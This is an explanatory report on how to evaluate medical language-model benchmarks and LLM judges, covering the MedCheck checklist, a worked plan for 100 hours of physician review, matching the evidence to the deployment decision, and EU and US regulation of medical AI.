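A well-reported score can still come from a poor benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, introduces a checklist called MedCheck. Its 46 criteria follow a benchmark through five stages, from design to long-term upkeep. The researchers applied it to 56 medical benchmarks:

| Stage | Criteria | Findings among the 56 benchmarks |
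|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 25 (45%) did not build safety and fairness into the design; 19 (34%) measured a single dimension, such as accuracy |
| Data | 11 | 49 (88%) did not address contamination; 31 (55%) had no clear data audit or expert review |
| Scoring method | 8 | 50 (89%) did not test whether models cope with altered inputs; 51 (91%) did not test how they handle uncertainty |
| Validation | 6 | 30 (54%) gave a convincing analysis of whether the content covers the field; 21 (38%) used highly realistic scenarios |
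| Documentation and upkeep | 9 | 45 (80%) had no clear maintenance plan; 35 (63%) had no public channel for feedback |

The scores behind these figures are rough. A language model scored each benchmark from its paper and documentation, and three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics then adjusted the scores. Seeing the model's scores first may have influenced the researchers, just as wrong suggestions swayed the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The results for maintenance are the most believable, because a reader can easily check whether a benchmark has a maintenance plan.

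Some criteria also matter more than others. Half of the benchmarks used no formal medical standard, such as a coding system for diagnoses. That would be a fault in a test of medical coding, but a collection of patients' questions may not need such a standard.

A high MedCheck score also doesn't show that a benchmark's scoring works. HealthBench earned 87% of the available points, compared with 55% for MedQA. Yet in Farrow and colleagues' experiment, HealthBench's rubrics did not score the original answer higher than the version with a planted error in 69% of pairs. MedCheck is useful for checking whether developers followed sound practice, but it doesn't replace a test with planted errors.

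*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* proposes a more demanding standard, in which developers attach explicit claims to each benchmark and hospital systems test whether the evidence supports them. For example, a developer might claim that models with higher scores write better discharge summaries, and a hospital could check this using its own records. This would take more work than filling in a checklist, but it would address the question buyers care about.

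### Maintaining a benchmark

Benchmarks need upkeep because guidelines change, users find wrong reference answers, and public questions end up in training data. A maintainer should number every release, list each changed question or answer and explain why it changed, and keep the old releases available. Someone also has to be responsible for this after the original researchers move on.

New releases of a benchmark make scores harder to compare over time. Suppose an older model scored 70% on the first release, and a newer model scores 80% on the second. If the older model scores 78% on the second release, only two points of the apparent ten-point improvement come from the newer model. Maintainers should therefore run several older models on each new release, rather than just one, because changes to the benchmark may help some models more than others.

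The automated judge needs similar care. If it is a closed model, the company can update or withdraw it, which changes the benchmark even if every question stays the same. Evaluators who keep the old answers and the physicians' ratings of them can test a replacement judge on the same material.

MedCheck suggests two precautions against contamination. One is to add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets AI companies find the benchmark and remove it from their training data. The other is to use material from after a known date. A canary string works only if the companies look for it, so newly written questions offer better protection.

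### A plan for 100 physician hours

Imagine a hospital that is considering software to draft replies to patients' messages. It has collected 2,000 past messages, and nurses have written a short reference answer for each from the hospital's guidelines. An LLM judge will compare every draft with the reference answer and flag any that it considers unsafe. The hospital can spare 100 hours of physician time. At ten minutes per review, that pays for 600 reviews:

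| Task | Reviews | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Check 100 random reference answers | 100 | How often the reference answers are wrong |
| Rate 200 random drafts, with two physicians for each | 400 | How good the drafts are, how often they are dangerous, and how well physicians agree with each other and with the judge |
| Rate 100 of the drafts that the judge flagged | 100 | What kinds of serious error occur, and how many flags are justified |

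The reference answers come first because the judge relies on them. If physicians find eight wrong answers among the 100, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 4% and 15%. At 8%, 152 of the unchecked answers would also be wrong. The physicians should look for a common cause, such as an outdated guideline, so that the nurses can correct all the affected answers before the judge starts.

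The hospital should shuffle the flagged drafts in with the random ones and hide the judge's verdicts.

Suppose four of the 200 random drafts are dangerous, a rate of 2% with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 5%. The judge flags 160 of the 2,000 drafts, and physicians confirm a danger in 25 of the 100 flagged drafts they read.

The flagged drafts alone are not enough to estimate the rate of harm, even though they include more dangerous ones to count, because they leave out every dangerous draft that the judge missed. The 40 dangerous drafts among the 160 flagged are 2% of all 2,000 drafts. The *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that judges caught between 13% and 90% of serious errors. If the hospital's judge catches 90%, the 40 it caught imply about 44 dangerous drafts in total, or 2.2%. If it catches 13%, they imply about 308, or 15%.

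The random sample helps to tell these cases apart because it includes drafts that the judge passed. Suppose the judge had flagged three of the four dangerous drafts in the sample and missed one. One miss among the sample's 184 unflagged drafts suggests about ten among all 1,840. The total number of dangerous drafts would then be around 50, or 2.5%. But an estimate based on one miss is imprecise. The actual number of misses could be anywhere from 2 to 55, so the judge could be catching as few as 42% of the dangerous drafts. The judge is probably not as bad as the worst one in Essen, but the hospital doesn't yet have enough evidence to leave safety to it.

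The plan sets aside no time for third opinions. If the two physicians disagree in 20 cases about whether a draft is dangerous, settling those cases takes more than three hours. The hospital could free up that time by doing 80 reviews in the flagged group instead of 100, which would be nearly as useful.

Choosing between two products would require splitting the ratings differently. The 400 ratings would cover only 100 messages, because each message would have two drafts and two physicians would rate each draft. If one product wins 45 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 25, it leads by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so the hospital still wouldn't know which is better. In that case it may be sensible to use fewer ratings on the flagged drafts and more on the comparison.

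### The case for more automation

A hundred hours is a lot for a small clinic. An automated judge costs far less, as HealthBench's grading showed, and can grade a new version of a model overnight.

Evaluation can also be too slow to be useful. Suh and colleagues' review, published in March 2026, included 246 studies, of which 153 were about GPT-4 and 85 were about GPT-3.5. A careful result about a model that hospitals no longer buy doesn't help them choose a current one. Delay can harm patients too, if it keeps a good tool out of use.

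But physician review probably causes little of this delay. Ten physicians each working five hours a week would finish the hospital's plan in two weeks. Writing, peer review and publication take much longer, and a hospital can act on its own results without waiting for a journal. Much of the physicians' work also carries over to the next model. The corrected reference answers remain useful until the guidelines change, and the hospital can test a new judge on the drafts already rated. It mainly needs physicians to rate a random sample of the new model's drafts.

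Grading more drafts automatically would not remove the need for that sample, because it doesn't correct the judge's errors. Automation makes most sense where a wrong verdict would do little harm and someone is likely to notice it later.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that benchmarks should serve only to find promising models or methods, never to justify putting them into use. It points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have benefited patients. This is a sound rule for clinical use, but hospitals and developers also make smaller decisions that need less evidence:

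| Decision | Automated scores | Physician review | Study with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking versions of one model | Usually enough | An occasional random sample, and another whenever the style of the answers changes | Not needed |
| Choosing between products | Enough to drop weak candidates | A blinded comparison of the finalists | Useful if the products work very differently |
| Use with a clinician checking every output | Useful for monitoring | A random sample to estimate the rate of serious errors | Needed, with the clinicians who will do the checking |
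| Use without a clinician | Useful for monitoring | A sample large enough to detect rare harm | Needed, with patients, and randomised if possible |

A developer comparing versions of one model can usually rely on a fixed benchmark and a fixed judge. If the judge wrongly scores the new version higher, the developer may lose some work, but no patient has seen the result. A small set of answers with planted errors makes this safer, because the developer can use it to check whether the judge still detects the errors after its prompt changes. The fair comparison described earlier is the right method for choosing between products, and automated scores can keep the number of finalists small.

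Supervised use is harder to justify than it may seem, because hospitals often rely on a clinician's check as the safeguard, and how well that check works also has to be measured. If 2.5% of drafts are dangerous and clinicians miss 70% of those, 175 dangerous replies out of 10,000 will reach patients. The 70% is roughly the failure rate in the simulation that Epocrates reported, and clinicians in a real clinic might do better or worse.

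The hospital can give its own staff drafts with planted errors in a test system. It should also have some of them write replies without drafts, since clinicians make mistakes on their own. The hospital can then see whether clinicians send fewer dangerous replies with the software than without it, and how much time it saves.

When patients use a system without a clinician, the evaluation also has to test how they use it. Ram (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, attributes gaps between evaluation and real use, like the one in Bean and colleagues' trial, to two kinds of hidden assumption. Some are about the task, such as that patients will mention every important symptom, and others are about outcomes, such as that better advice on paper leads to better health. Watching people use the system can test the task assumptions, but testing the outcome assumptions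 requires data on what happened to patients. Such data are scarce, and the rehabilitation review found that direct evidence of this kind "remained extremely limited".

The 100-hour plan could not justify unsupervised use, however well the software did. Even if none of the 200 random drafts were dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 150 in every 10,000 replies. A trial should compare the system with the care patients would otherwise get, because that may be a two-week wait for an answer, and an imperfect system could be better. Most trials are also too small to detect rare harm, so the hospital would have to keep checking random replies after launch. The launch should preferably start with low-risk requests, such as questions about appointments.

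### What regulators require

In the European Union, the required evidence depends on what the maker says its software is for. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosing or treating patients. An independent assessor, called a notified body, has to approve most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The maker must provide a clinical evaluation showing that the product is safe and performs as intended, and must keep collecting evidence after it goes on sale. A benchmark score can support the technical part of this evaluation, but it usually can't replace clinical data.

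The EU's AI Act adds requirements for medical devices that contain AI and need a notified body's approval. Makers must test these "high-risk" systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance, state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, and design them so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that these products still include medical devices. For a separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027.

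These requirements may change before they take effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment that set the current dates, allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the wider reform containing this proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). National governments must also agree to it.

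In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some tools that support clinicians' decisions. Among other conditions, an exempt tool must let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Tools that advise patients directly don't qualify for this exemption.

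For many products that need FDA clearance, the company has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which it can sometimes do by comparing performance, without a new clinical trial. High-risk products need scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can also authorise a plan for future changes, so the company doesn't have to apply again for each update the plan covers. A hospital that buys an exempt tool can't assume the FDA has reviewed any evidence about it, and the hospital's own evaluation may be the only independent one.
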